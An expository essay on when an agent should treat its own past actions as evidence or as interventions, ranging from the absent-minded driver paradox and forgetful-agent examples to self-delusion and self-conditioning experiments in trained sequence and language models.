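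Let B(s) be the agent's belief about the hidden state after a history h if it treats its past actions as interventions. This belief combines the prior P(s) with the probabilities of the observations. If the agent conditions on its past actions as well, its belief is

P(s | h) = B(s) × L(s) / Σ B(s′) × L(s′)

where L(s) = ∏ₖ P(aₖ | s, hₖ)

The sum runs over all hidden states s′. L(s) is the probability of the agent's actions in state s, with each action conditioned on the history before it.

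If L(s) is the same in every state where B(s) > 0, it cancels and P(s | h) equals B(s). Conversely, if the two beliefs match, L(s) must equal the denominator in each of those states, so it is constant across them because the denominator does not depend on s. Conditioning and intervening therefore agree exactly when the probability of the past actions, given the remembered history, does not vary with the hidden state.

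The condition applies to the product of the factors, so evidence from different actions can cancel. Suppose the doctor with the unnoticed hunch decides on two separate occasions whether to treat the same patient, and the hunch sways her equally each time. If she treats once and abstains once, L(s) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both states. Her belief that the disease is severe stays at 0.5 under both methods, although conditioning on the treatment alone would have raised it to 0.9 and conditioning on the abstention alone would have lowered it to 0.1.

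### Complete memory

An agent with complete memory remembers every past action and everything it based those actions on. Its actions depend only on that memory and perhaps on a random device independent of the hidden state s. Each factor P(aₖ | s, hₖ) is then π(aₖ | hₖ), which does not contain s, so the policy cancels from the agent's beliefs about s. Two agents with the same history but different policies should therefore have the same beliefs about s, and an agent does not need to know which policy it followed.

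In the two-stage hospital, 80% of patients with the symptom and without the first treatment have severe disease. A doctor who remembers the symptom should keep that figure whether or not she then gave the second treatment. Her decision depended only on the symptom and chance, so it gives her no further evidence about severity.

Game theorists call a closely related property perfect recall. They group situations that an agent cannot tell apart into an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define perfect recall as requiring that all situations in an information set have the same sequence of earlier information sets and actions. They note that under perfect recall the agent's beliefs do not depend on its earlier choices. In their framework, a policy assigns actions to information sets, so the hidden state can influence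 an action only through what the agent knows at the time. The condition can therefore fail only if the agent forgets something. The model of Everitt and colleagues also allows influences that the agent never notices.

Standard methods for planning under uncertainty rely on the same cancellation. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. The agent keeps a belief b(s). After taking action a and observing e, it replaces this belief with

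b′(s′) ∝ P(e | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The formula includes the action as a cause of the new state and the observation, but it has no factor for the probability of choosing that action. Suppose a patient has severe disease with probability 0.5, and a treatment turns severe disease mild with probability 0.4. Treating the patient lowers the probability of severe disease to 0.3. If the patient then shows a symptom that appears in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, that probability rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Without the treatment, it would have risen to 0.8. The difference is due entirely to the treatment's effect on the disease.

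Leaving out the factor for the choice is correct if the agent chooses its actions based on b. Such an agent can also discard its history and store only b, because every history that leads to b supports the same belief about s. More generally, an agent can forget its history without harm if it keeps a summary of everything relevant to the hidden state.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses a similar update for an agent who does not know which causal model is true. After each intervention, she multiplies the probability of each model by the probability of what she observed under that model. Because she chooses on the basis of her beliefs, she loses no information by leaving her choice out of the evidence. She may still never learn which model is true. In one example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise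 otherwise. The sunrise always fits this belief, and nobody ever skips the ritual to test it.

### An influence that memory does not record

The condition fails if the hidden state influences an action by a route missing from the agent's memory. In the toxoplasmosis problem, infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. If occasions are independent given infection status, each kitten that someone remembers petting multiplies their odds of infection by four, and each kitten they remember leaving alone divides the odds by four. Someone who petted three kittens out of three should put the probability of infection at 64/65, or about 0.98, while someone who petted three out of six should put it at 0.5. Someone who treated these acts as interventions would keep the prior of 0.5 in both cases.

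Now suppose that the parasite works through an urge, which 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel, and that people pet a kitten exactly when they feel it. For someone who notices and remembers the urge, as for the smoker who notices a craving, petting is no further evidence of infection. Conditioning and intervening on it therefore give the same probability of infection, which is 0.8 rather than 0.5. The person infers from the urge what they would otherwise have had to infer from the act.

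### A forgotten signal

The condition can also fail when an agent knew its reason for acting but has since forgotten it. Suppose s is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees a signal that matches s 80% of the time and writes the signal, 0 or 1, on a page. Later it remembers writing the number but not seeing the signal.

If the mark is 1, the probability that s = 1 is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

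An agent that enters the mark as do(mark = 1) cuts the mark's dependence on the signal, so it cannot use its own mark as evidence and is left with a probability of 0.5 that s = 1. It refuses a bet that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if s = 1, although accepting would gain it 0.1 on average.

Given the signal the agent remembers, the probability that it wrote 1 is the same in both hidden states, because the signal determined what it wrote. Once the agent forgets the signal, the same act becomes evidence about the hidden state, because the probability of writing 1 is then 0.8 if s = 1 and 0.2 if s = 0.

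How much the agent can learn from the mark depends on the policy it followed when writing it.

| Policy for writing the mark | Probability that s = 1 after mark 1 | Probability that s = 1 after mark 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the signal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Write the opposite of the signal | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Write 1 if the signal is 1, otherwise toss a coin | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Always write 1 | 0.5 | Never happens |

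With complete memory the policy cancels, but an agent that forgets needs to know its own policy to interpret its own past.

### Intervening on the policy, then conditioning on memory

A single rule covers both complete memory and the forgotten signal. Write m for everything the agent now remembers. The agent first intervenes on its policy and then conditions on m:

P(s | m, do(π)) = P(s, m | do(π)) / P(m | do(π))

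To calculate this, we replace every action factor in the joint distribution with π. For each hidden state, we then add the probabilities of the histories that would leave the agent with memory m, and divide by the total over all states. For a mark of 1, the sums are 0.4 for s = 1 and 0.1 for s = 0, so the probability that s = 1 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The intervention do(mark = 1) fixes the mark regardless of the signal, while do(π) replaces the rule for writing the mark. The new rule still responds to the signal, so the mark remains evidence about s. With complete memory, only one history fits m, so π cancels and the result is B(s).

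The rule gives the right answer only if π is the policy that actually produced the actions. Suppose an agent finds a mark of 1 and thinks there is a 75% chance that its policy was to copy the signal and a 25% chance that it was to write 1 every time. The weights for s = 1 and s = 0 are

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.425

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2

so the probability of s = 1 is 0.425 / 0.625 = 0.68. If the agent had assumed that it always copied the signal, it would have been overconfident.

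Unnoticed influences cause a more serious problem. The doctor with the hunch might think her policy is to treat half of her patients at random. If she intervenes on that policy and conditions on having treated a patient, she gets a 0.5 probability of severe disease instead of 0.9. Replacing do(a) with do(π) does not help, because the π she has in mind leaves out the hunch. She would get the right figure if she added the hunch to the model as an observation and specified how she actually responds to it. The calculation would then have the same form as the one for the forgotten signal.

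These cases also differ in what the agent can change. The agent with the notebook adopted its rule for writing marks, while the doctor never adopted a rule about hunches. If she now starts to follow a fixed protocol, her future treatments will no longer be evidence of severity, but her past ones still will be. Intervening on the new protocol correctly predicts its results, but treating her earlier choices as interventions would ignore what they reveal about severity. The imitator in the prize-or-frog problem made the opposite mistake by interpreting its random pick as though it had chosen with the expert's knowledge.

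### Forgetting which case one is in

Any action can work like a mark if the agent's policy makes it depend on something the agent later forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a problem of this kind, illustrated here with simple numbers. An agent sees a coin land and can either stop or go on. Stopping pays 2 after heads and 0 after tails. If the agent goes on, it forgets how the coin landed and has to guess. A correct guess pays 3 and a wrong one pays 0.

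The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails and guess tails, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. An agent that follows this plan and has to guess can infer that the coin landed tails, since it would otherwise have stopped. If it treated its choice to go on as an intervention, it would put the probability of tails at 0.5 and have no reason to prefer one guess to the other.

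The plan can also stop looking best while the agent is carrying it out. After seeing heads, the agent would like to go on and guess heads, to get 3 instead of 2. But by the time it has to guess, it will have forgotten both the coin and the change of plan. It will then assume that it followed the original plan, so it will guess tails and get nothing.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) discuss Pierpaolo Battigalli's proposal that an agent reconsidering its plan cannot change what it will do at a later point that it also expected to reach under the original plan. They answer that an agent may be able to pass on an instruction even if it cannot pass on the information behind it. For example, an officer might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire. In the coin example,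 an agent that can leave itself an instruction should plan from the start to do so. It then always goes on and always guesses correctly, so the plan is worth 3.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent may also forget whether it has already acted. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver sits in a bar planning his way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he must spend the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

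He therefore has to use the same rule at both exits. If he continues with probability p each time, his policy is worth

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest when he continues with probability p = 2/3 at each exit, which gives 4/3. Always continuing gives 1, always exiting gives 0, and tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. Randomising helps because it gives him some chance of continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second. Following a 1957 result by John Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at the time of acting can beat every deterministic policy only in problems with this kind of absent-mindedness.

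When the driver arrives at an exit, he may wonder which one it is. Intervening on the policy and conditioning on his memory does not fully answer this, because all he knows is that he is at an exit, which happens on every trip. On some trips he reaches both exits, so "This is the first exit" is true at one and false at the other, and has no single truth value for the whole trip.

Piccione and Rubinstein calculate the driver's belief about which exit he is at by counting visits. If he continues with probability p = 2/3, then in 300 trips he arrives at the first exit 300 times and at the second 200 times, so he should believe that he is at the first with probability 3/5. The general formula is 1/(1 + p). This belief depends on his policy, because the more often he continues, the more often he reaches the second exit.

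Another method splits each trip equally between the exits the driver visits on it. Of the 300 trips, 100 end at the first exit and 200 include both exits, so the first exit gets all of the 100 and half of the 200. That makes 200 of 300 trips, or a probability of 2/3. Splitting trips this way corresponds to the halfer position in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and counting every visit corresponds to the thirder position.

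Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which method is right, but they show that an agent that splits trips can lose money. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent down a road with one stop or a road with two, and the agent cannot tell the stops apart. If it splits trips, it gives the one-stop road a probability of 1/2. At every stop it accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-stop road and loses $1 on the two-stop road. But it loses twice on the two-stop road, so it loses an average of $0.45 per trip.

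### A change of mind without new information

The paradox is simplest if the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to continue at both exits, which gives a payoff of 1. When he arrives at an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving the highway appears to have an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences have not changed.

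The conflict remains if he can randomise. Write α for his probability of being at the first exit, and suppose he takes his present choice of p to apply at this exit and at any later one. The expected payoff is then

α × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3p)

The best choice of p is (7α − 3) / (6α), provided this lies between 0 and 1. With α = 3/5 it is 1/3, although he planned to continue with probability 2/3. By this calculation, changing to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who always reasoned this way and continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would average only V(1/3) = 1.

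The driver's belief should also change if he adopts the new policy. With p = 1/3 he would reach the second exit less often, so α would be 3/4, and the formula would then recommend p = 1/2. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only policy that the formula recommends when α is calculated from that same policy. It is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he would get by following his plan.

Even if the driver keeps to his plan, he values it at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 at an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains this kind of change with a passenger who makes no driving decisions. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, and the passenger cannot tell the exits apart. At the start, the probability that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an exit, the passenger assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first, so the probability that the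 car will pass both becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Suppose the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. The ticket has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an exit, and both valuations are correct. A passenger who buys at every exit holds two tickets on trips that reach the second exit, where a ticket is worth more than its price on average, and only one on other trips. This policy gains $5 per trip on average. Aumann and colleagues conclude that a forgetful person's probabilities can change without new information and without inconsistency.

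### One exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has no reason to abandon his plan. As Piccione and Rubinstein quote them, a driver at one intersection "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". He knows that he would reason the same way at the other intersection, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out.

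On this view, the driver keeps the probability of continuing at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and considers his present act alone. With α = 3/5, the two options are worth

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent between them, so he has no reason not to randomise as planned.

The tie occurs because the net gain from continuing is proportional to the slope of V(p), which is zero at the best policy. Continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses 3 at the second. The driver reaches the second exit on a fraction p of his trips, so the net gain per trip is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of V(p). Counting visits divides this gain by the average number of exits he reaches per trip, 1 + p, which does not change its sign. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that the best policy always passes the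 test if the agent counts visits and considers one act at a time. This result underlies the reply to Newcomb's problem that the agent might be a simulation.

By contrast, the calculation that recommended 1/3 counts some payoffs twice. When a trip reaches both exits, its payoff is counted at each one, though the driver is paid only once. A commenter on the forum post *the absent minded driver* shows that adjusting α to the new policy does not remove the error. With α = 1/(1 + p), the expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53.

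A driver who treats his choice as fixing both exits can avoid this mistake by splitting trips instead of counting visits. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern showed that his expected payoff at an exit then equals his expected payoff in the bar, so he again chooses 2/3. He also avoids the costly bet on the two roads, because he realises that accepting it means accepting at every stop. He therefore avoids trouble if he counts visits when considering one act at a time and splits trips when choosing for every occasion at once.

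### Objections to fixing the other act

If the driver cannot randomise, no policy passes the test that considers one act at a time. A driver who always continues would gain by exiting just this once, and one who always exits would gain by continuing just this once. Yet always continuing is clearly the better of the two plans. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case, and they see no reason why rationality should require a randomising device.

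A bad policy can also pass a test that changes only one choice at a time. Suppose someone chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. Going right twice gives a reward of 2, going left twice gives 1, and one of each gives 0. A person who plans to go left both times cannot gain by changing just one choice, although going right both times would double the reward. To find the best policy, an agent therefore has to compare whole policies before it starts.

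Other replies change the description of the problem. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that a well-formulated problem never puts two decisions on the same path into one information set. He treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this model rules out, by definition, the driver controlling his later action. The model also adds a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. That solution has an expected payoff of 2, which the driver could never achieve.

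Piccione and Rubinstein also object more generally to holding the driver's act at the other exit fixed. Their critics had called control over that act a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what process could convince the driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. An evidentialist would ask the same question. Aumann and colleagues can answer, as a causalist would, that evidence about the other act is not control over it.

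The forum post suggests that the driver avoid the dispute by recalculating the best plan at each exit and following it, without asking which exit he is at. This works because V(p) does not contain α. Piccione and Rubinstein also think committing to the best plan is the right rule, but they are undecided about how to resolve the paradox.

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein add a variant in which the present choice can fix the later one. A computer program chooses the driver's action at each exit. He can accept its choice, or he can replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If the driver assumes that he accepted the original at any earlier exit, his probability α of being at the first exit is 3/5. Replacing the program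 then has an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for accepting its choice. Piccione and Rubinstein think that, intuitively, a rational driver should accept the output of a program that computes the rational policy, so they take this result as another sign that the problem is ambiguous.

A comparison of whole policies, which they do not make, shows that the driver has some reason to use the replacement. If he replaces the program with probability q whenever he has the chance, his policy is worth

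q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2/3 × [3q + 2(1 − q)] = 4/3 + q/3 − 2q²/3

Replacing the program a quarter of the time is worth 1.375, compared with 4/3 for never replacing it and 1 for always replacing it. The option helps the driver because a replacement made at the first exit is still in force at the second, which partly makes up for his lack of memory. Under this policy α is 2/3, and accepting and replacing are both worth 5/3 at an exit, so he has no reason to depart from it.

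## What trained sequence models show

The agents discussed so far have a causal model and can choose which of its factors to keep, but a trained sequence model doesn't allow this choice. It is a single function, fitted to records, that gives a probability for each possible next item in a sequence based on the items so far. Language models work this way, with words or parts of words as the items. The same function can predict what somebody else will do, or it can act if one draws an item from its probabilities and carries it out. How it treats its own past actions depends on its training data.

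### What an expert's records teach

During training, the penalty for each item in the records is −log of the probability the function gave that item. After any given history, the average penalty is lowest when the function's probabilities match the conditional probabilities in the records, meaning how often each item came next after that history. When the function later acts, its own action joins the history in the same form as an expert's action, so it predicts the next item as though an expert had made the choice.

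Counting cases in the five-armed bandit shows whether such a function learns 0.27 or 0.14, the two probabilities given earlier. The table compares 500 cases in which the expert pulled arm 3 first with 500 in which an agent that did not know the best arm pulled arm 3.

| | Expert pulled arm 3 | Agent pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where arm 3 is the best | 300 | 100 |
| Losses where arm 3 is the best | 75 | 25 |
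| Losses where another arm is the best | 150 | 300 |
| Cases after a loss where the expert's next choice is arm 3 | 60 of 225 | 45 of 325 |
| Share | 0.27 | 0.14 |

A function fitted to the expert's records learns 0.27, but the correct value for an agent that pulled arm 3 itself is 0.14. More records only bring the estimate closer to 0.27, because the expert's knowledge of the best arm influences every record. One could correct for this influence if the records included which arm was best, but they don't.

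Ortega and colleagues show why a trainer cannot solve this problem by rearranging the records. If the agent pulls arm 4 where the record shows the expert pulling arm 3, the record does not show what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to another record that starts with arm 4, but the best arm may be different there, since the expert mostly pulls arm 4 when arm 4 is best. The problem remains even if the records contain every possible sequence. To solve it, the trainer needs assumptions about the hidden state, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded building such assumptions into training as an open problem.

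### Factual and counterfactual teaching

If the expert is available during training, the agent can learn the right probabilities. Ortega and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The trainer draws a hidden state s at random and reveals it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. The agent gives a probability for each action that the expert might choose next. It then draws its own action from these probabilities and performs it.
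3. The expert names the action it would have chosen after the same history. The agent's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to that action. Only the agent's own action enters the history.
4. The agent predicts the next observation, and the environment responds to the agent's action. The penalty is −log of the probability that the agent gave to the actual observation.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.

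Step 3 is counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action never takes place, and step 4 is factual teaching. The training algorithm does not penalize the agent for the action it drew. It must also treat that action as a fixed input, so that training does not adjust the agent's probabilities through it.

The agent chose its actions without knowing the hidden state s, so among training episodes that share a history, the factors for its own actions cancel, as they do under do(π). Each hidden state therefore occurs among these episodes as often as it should if past actions are interventions. The expert's answers then follow the Bayesian control rule, and the agent minimises its penalty by matching them. In the bandit, this gives 0.14. The trained function takes an ordinary history as input and never computes do(a) explicitly, because the training method has already built the intervention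 into its probabilities.

The procedure resembles DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, in which an expert also supplies the right action in situations that the learner has reached by itself. But DAgger addresses a different problem, in which a learner's small mistakes can lead it into situations that the expert's records do not cover, where it makes larger mistakes. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But a hidden confounder biases even a learner that predicts the expert's records perfectly.

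Both methods need an expert who can answer after any history the learner produces, and counterfactual teaching also needs the expert to know the hidden state. Conversation adds a difficulty because the same word may come from the model or the user. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word and its intervened version as separate symbols and training the model on both. For three items with two possible values each, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64.

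### One's own exploration and other agents' records

An agent can also learn from its own experience, without an expert. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that conditional and interventional probabilities agree in such data. Rewards come after actions, so rewards cannot cause actions. The two probabilities could then differ only if the conditioning left out a common cause of the action and the reward. But an agent that explores for itself knows what it based its actions on and can condition on it.

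One example is an injured athlete, who is less likely to shoot at goal and less likely to score. Suppose that half of all chances fall to injured players. Healthy players shoot 80% of the time and score with 30% of their shots, while injured players shoot 20% of the time and score with 10%. A coach whose records omit injuries finds that 26% of shots go in. If every player shot at every chance, only 20% would go in, so the coach would overestimate how often shooting leads to a goal. The player does not make this mistake, because the player knows about the injury.

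An agent can safely learn from other agents' data if the policy that produced the data used the same observations as the policy the agent is learning. Schulte and Poupart call this condition observation-equivalence. They think the records of Go masters used to train AlphaGo satisfy it, because the whole board is visible. The condition fails for a driving program that learns from human drivers but has no data on the tail lights they reacted to.

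The argument depends on the claim that an agent is "transparent to itself", which is close to assuming complete memory. This is reasonable for a program that computes its actions from stored inputs and random numbers. It would fail if engineers stored the actions but only some of the inputs, just as an agent may remember writing a mark but not the signal that prompted it. Schulte and Poupart also exclude questions asked in hindsight. For example, a player who passed and saw the attack fail may wonder whether a shot would have scored. The failure is evidence about that particular moment, so conditional probabilities are not enough to answer the question, even in the player's own data.

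### A padlock with a secret code

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, for self-delusion. It played a game in which the player flips one of a padlock's 15 switches each turn, and the padlock opens once all the switches match a code. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five are random in every game. The transformer was trained on records of experts who know the whole code, so their flips always open the lock. The transformer can learn the fixed digits but has to guess the others.

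Douglas and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between the model's forecast that the lock would open and the true probability. After training on the experts' games, the gap was 1.39. They then let the model play, labelled the games where it did not find the code as failures, and trained it further on these games. The gap fell to 0.18, but the share of games the model solved barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the further training mainly corrected its forecasts. The experts' records were still useful, since a model trained only on random play solved 0.05% of games.

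This is close to a pure case of self-delusion, because the researchers know the hidden state, and the experts' actions depend on it while the model's do not. Unfamiliar situations probably don't explain the error, since a good imitator's flips look like those of an expert with a different code. But the evidence comes from one small network and one artificial game.

### Asking for a high return

A Decision Transformer is another way to make an agent from records. It learns to predict each action from the history and the return, which is the total reward that followed. The user then enters a high return, and the model outputs the actions that went with such a return in its training data.

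*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this method can repeat actions that succeeded only by luck. In the paper's simplest example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. A third action is a worse gamble that never gives exactly 1. The records come from an agent that picked among the three at random. Out of 300 records, 100 show the safe action giving 1 and 50 show the first gamble giving 1. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the first gamble a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

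The error comes from conditioning on the return, which selects the occasions when the gamble succeeded. Conditioning on an action would give the correct average return for that action, because the actions in the records were random and there is no confounder. Ortega and colleagues describe the general problem by noting that choosing a goal is itself an action. If the agent conditions on its goal as though it had observed it, it draws false conclusions about things it has not influenced, in this case its luck.

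Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained in this way reliably reaches a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of the environment's responses unchanged. A return of 1 does not meet this condition, but an average return can. Their method, ESPER, groups the records so that membership of a group gives no information about luck, then replaces each return with its group's average. They compared ESPER with conditioning on the return and with conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible score on every task is 1.

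| Task | Conditioning on return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Each score averages only three training runs, and the paper is inconsistent about Connect Four, since its text gives 0.2 as the best score for conditioning on return. The puzzle gives clearer evidence that more data does not help a model that conditions on return. Increasing the training data from 5% of the records to all 5 million steps did not improve that model, whereas ESPER got closer to its targets.

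### Expecting to play badly later

Douglas and colleagues found a related error that does not require luck. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds pay 1, and any sequence that starts with a heart pays 1 with probability 1/2. All other sequences pay nothing. The model is trained on records of players who choose at random, so only a quarter of the games that start with a diamond are won, and two thirds of the winning games start with a heart. A model asked to win therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would be certain to win if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose two more diamonds.

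The model evaluates its first choice as though the old players were going to make the later ones. In the formula for V(π), it keeps the old players' factors for future actions where it should use its own policy. Training on records of Go masters could cause the same error, even though Go has no hidden information. A bold move may often be followed by a win because the strong players who choose it also play well afterwards.

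Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful games eliminates the error. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The model's chance of winning rises from 0.67 to 0.75, then 0.83, then 0.90. Repeated retraining would also stop the model from taking the gamble that Paster and colleagues describe, if success means a return of exactly 1. The model would gamble with probability 1/3 at first, then 1/5, then 1/9.

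They also tested retraining on noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model went first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining.

### The prediction about language models

In 2021, Ortega and colleagues predicted that language models would delude themselves. People who write text often know things the text does not state, so a model that generates text in their place is in the same position as the imitator in the prize-or-frog problem. In their invented example, a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. Douglas and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a model that does not know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell" and then treats that guess as evidence that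 Maxwell wrote it.

An experiment that isolates this effect needs a fact the model does not know, a statement the model guessed about it, and the same statement from an informed source for comparison. Later measurements show that a language model's earlier output affects what it does next, but they do not meet all of these requirements.

### Errors in the model's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 common words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models included seven from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three with more than 200 billion. Almost all of the seven smaller models got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, had made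 at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. The largest models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

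The design is an intervention because the researchers set the history and left the rest of the task unchanged. Errors that models make on their own are harder to interpret. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites a study of more than 50 models in which, when 15% of the earlier part of an answer was wrong, only about half of what followed was correct. If the models made those errors themselves, a hard task could have caused both the early errors and the later ones.

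Self-conditioning resembles self-delusion if we treat the reliability of the answers' author as the hidden state. Suppose half of the training text comes from careful authors who get 1% of answers wrong, and half from careless authors who get 40% wrong. Before any answers are seen, the probability of an error is 20.5%. After one wrong answer, the author is almost certainly careless, and the probability of another error rises to 39%. This inference is correct for someone reading the text. But a model that applies it to its own wrong answer when continuing the text will make more mistakes, even if it can add the numbers correctly. If the model treated that answer as an intervention, the probability of another error would stay at 20.5%.

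The experiment cannot show that the models make this inference, because the context contains everything needed for the sum and no fact about the task is hidden. Sinha and colleagues suggest a simpler connection with in-context learning, in which language models pick up a pattern from examples in their input. A history full of wrong answers is a set of bad examples. It would help to know how the model responds to the same wrong answers when they are attributed to someone else.

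They also read annotated records of failed runs on more realistic tests of agents. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. These estimates rely on subjective judgments about repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake for some reason other than having made it before.

### Copying and other effects of context

Copying explains much of a similar effect in very small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why such models repeat a tool call (a request to an outside program) that has just failed. It separates the effect of having the failed call in the context from the additional effect of marking it as failed. In four models with 0.14 to 0.6 billion parameters, the call's presence alone accounts for roughly 70% to 90% of the total effect. A model can therefore repeat a mistake by copying text in its context,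 without inferring anything about the world.

A model's own answer can also matter less than the rest of the conversation. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), three models answered questions they had previously answered correctly. With only the question and their first answer in the context, they gave 1 false answer in 111 cases. They gave 24 with the full conversation and none with no earlier conversation. Their correct first answers were evidently not the main cause of the false ones. The comparison does not show whether the cause was something the models said later or something the other party said.

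### Reasoning as a record of a calculation

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. At every step, the model received the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, so it could not wrongly treat those moves as evidence. It also received the reasoning it had written for the current step, and the researchers changed this text to test its influence.

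One test, run on 396 cases, combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made in that grid. Another test inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the model's choice when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

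These results show that the text influences the choice, but an agent that relies on its own reasoning is not necessarily deluded. Like the mark in the notebook, the reasoning may record the result of an earlier calculation, and an agent that treated it as an intervention would discard that result. The borrowed reasoning misleads because it came from a different grid. As the model reasoned, the probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 to 0.92. Okcu and colleagues found nearly the same rise in passages written before the model had named any move as its decision, so simple copying cannot explain all of the rise.

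### Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, whereas ordinary training rewards the most likely continuation of the text. Reinforcement learning also lets a model act on its own choices and learn from the results, and Schulte and Poupart consider this kind of data free of confounding.

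But these models also work out each turn's answer without referring to previous ones, and the system removes their earlier reasoning from the context. Even without new training, Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues let it see only the most recent turns. This remedy suits a running total, where only the last answer matters, but not tasks that depend on older information. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step when asked still made more mistakes after a history of errors. The results are therefore compatible with a benefit from reinforcement learning, but they do not separate it from the benefit of a fresh calculation.

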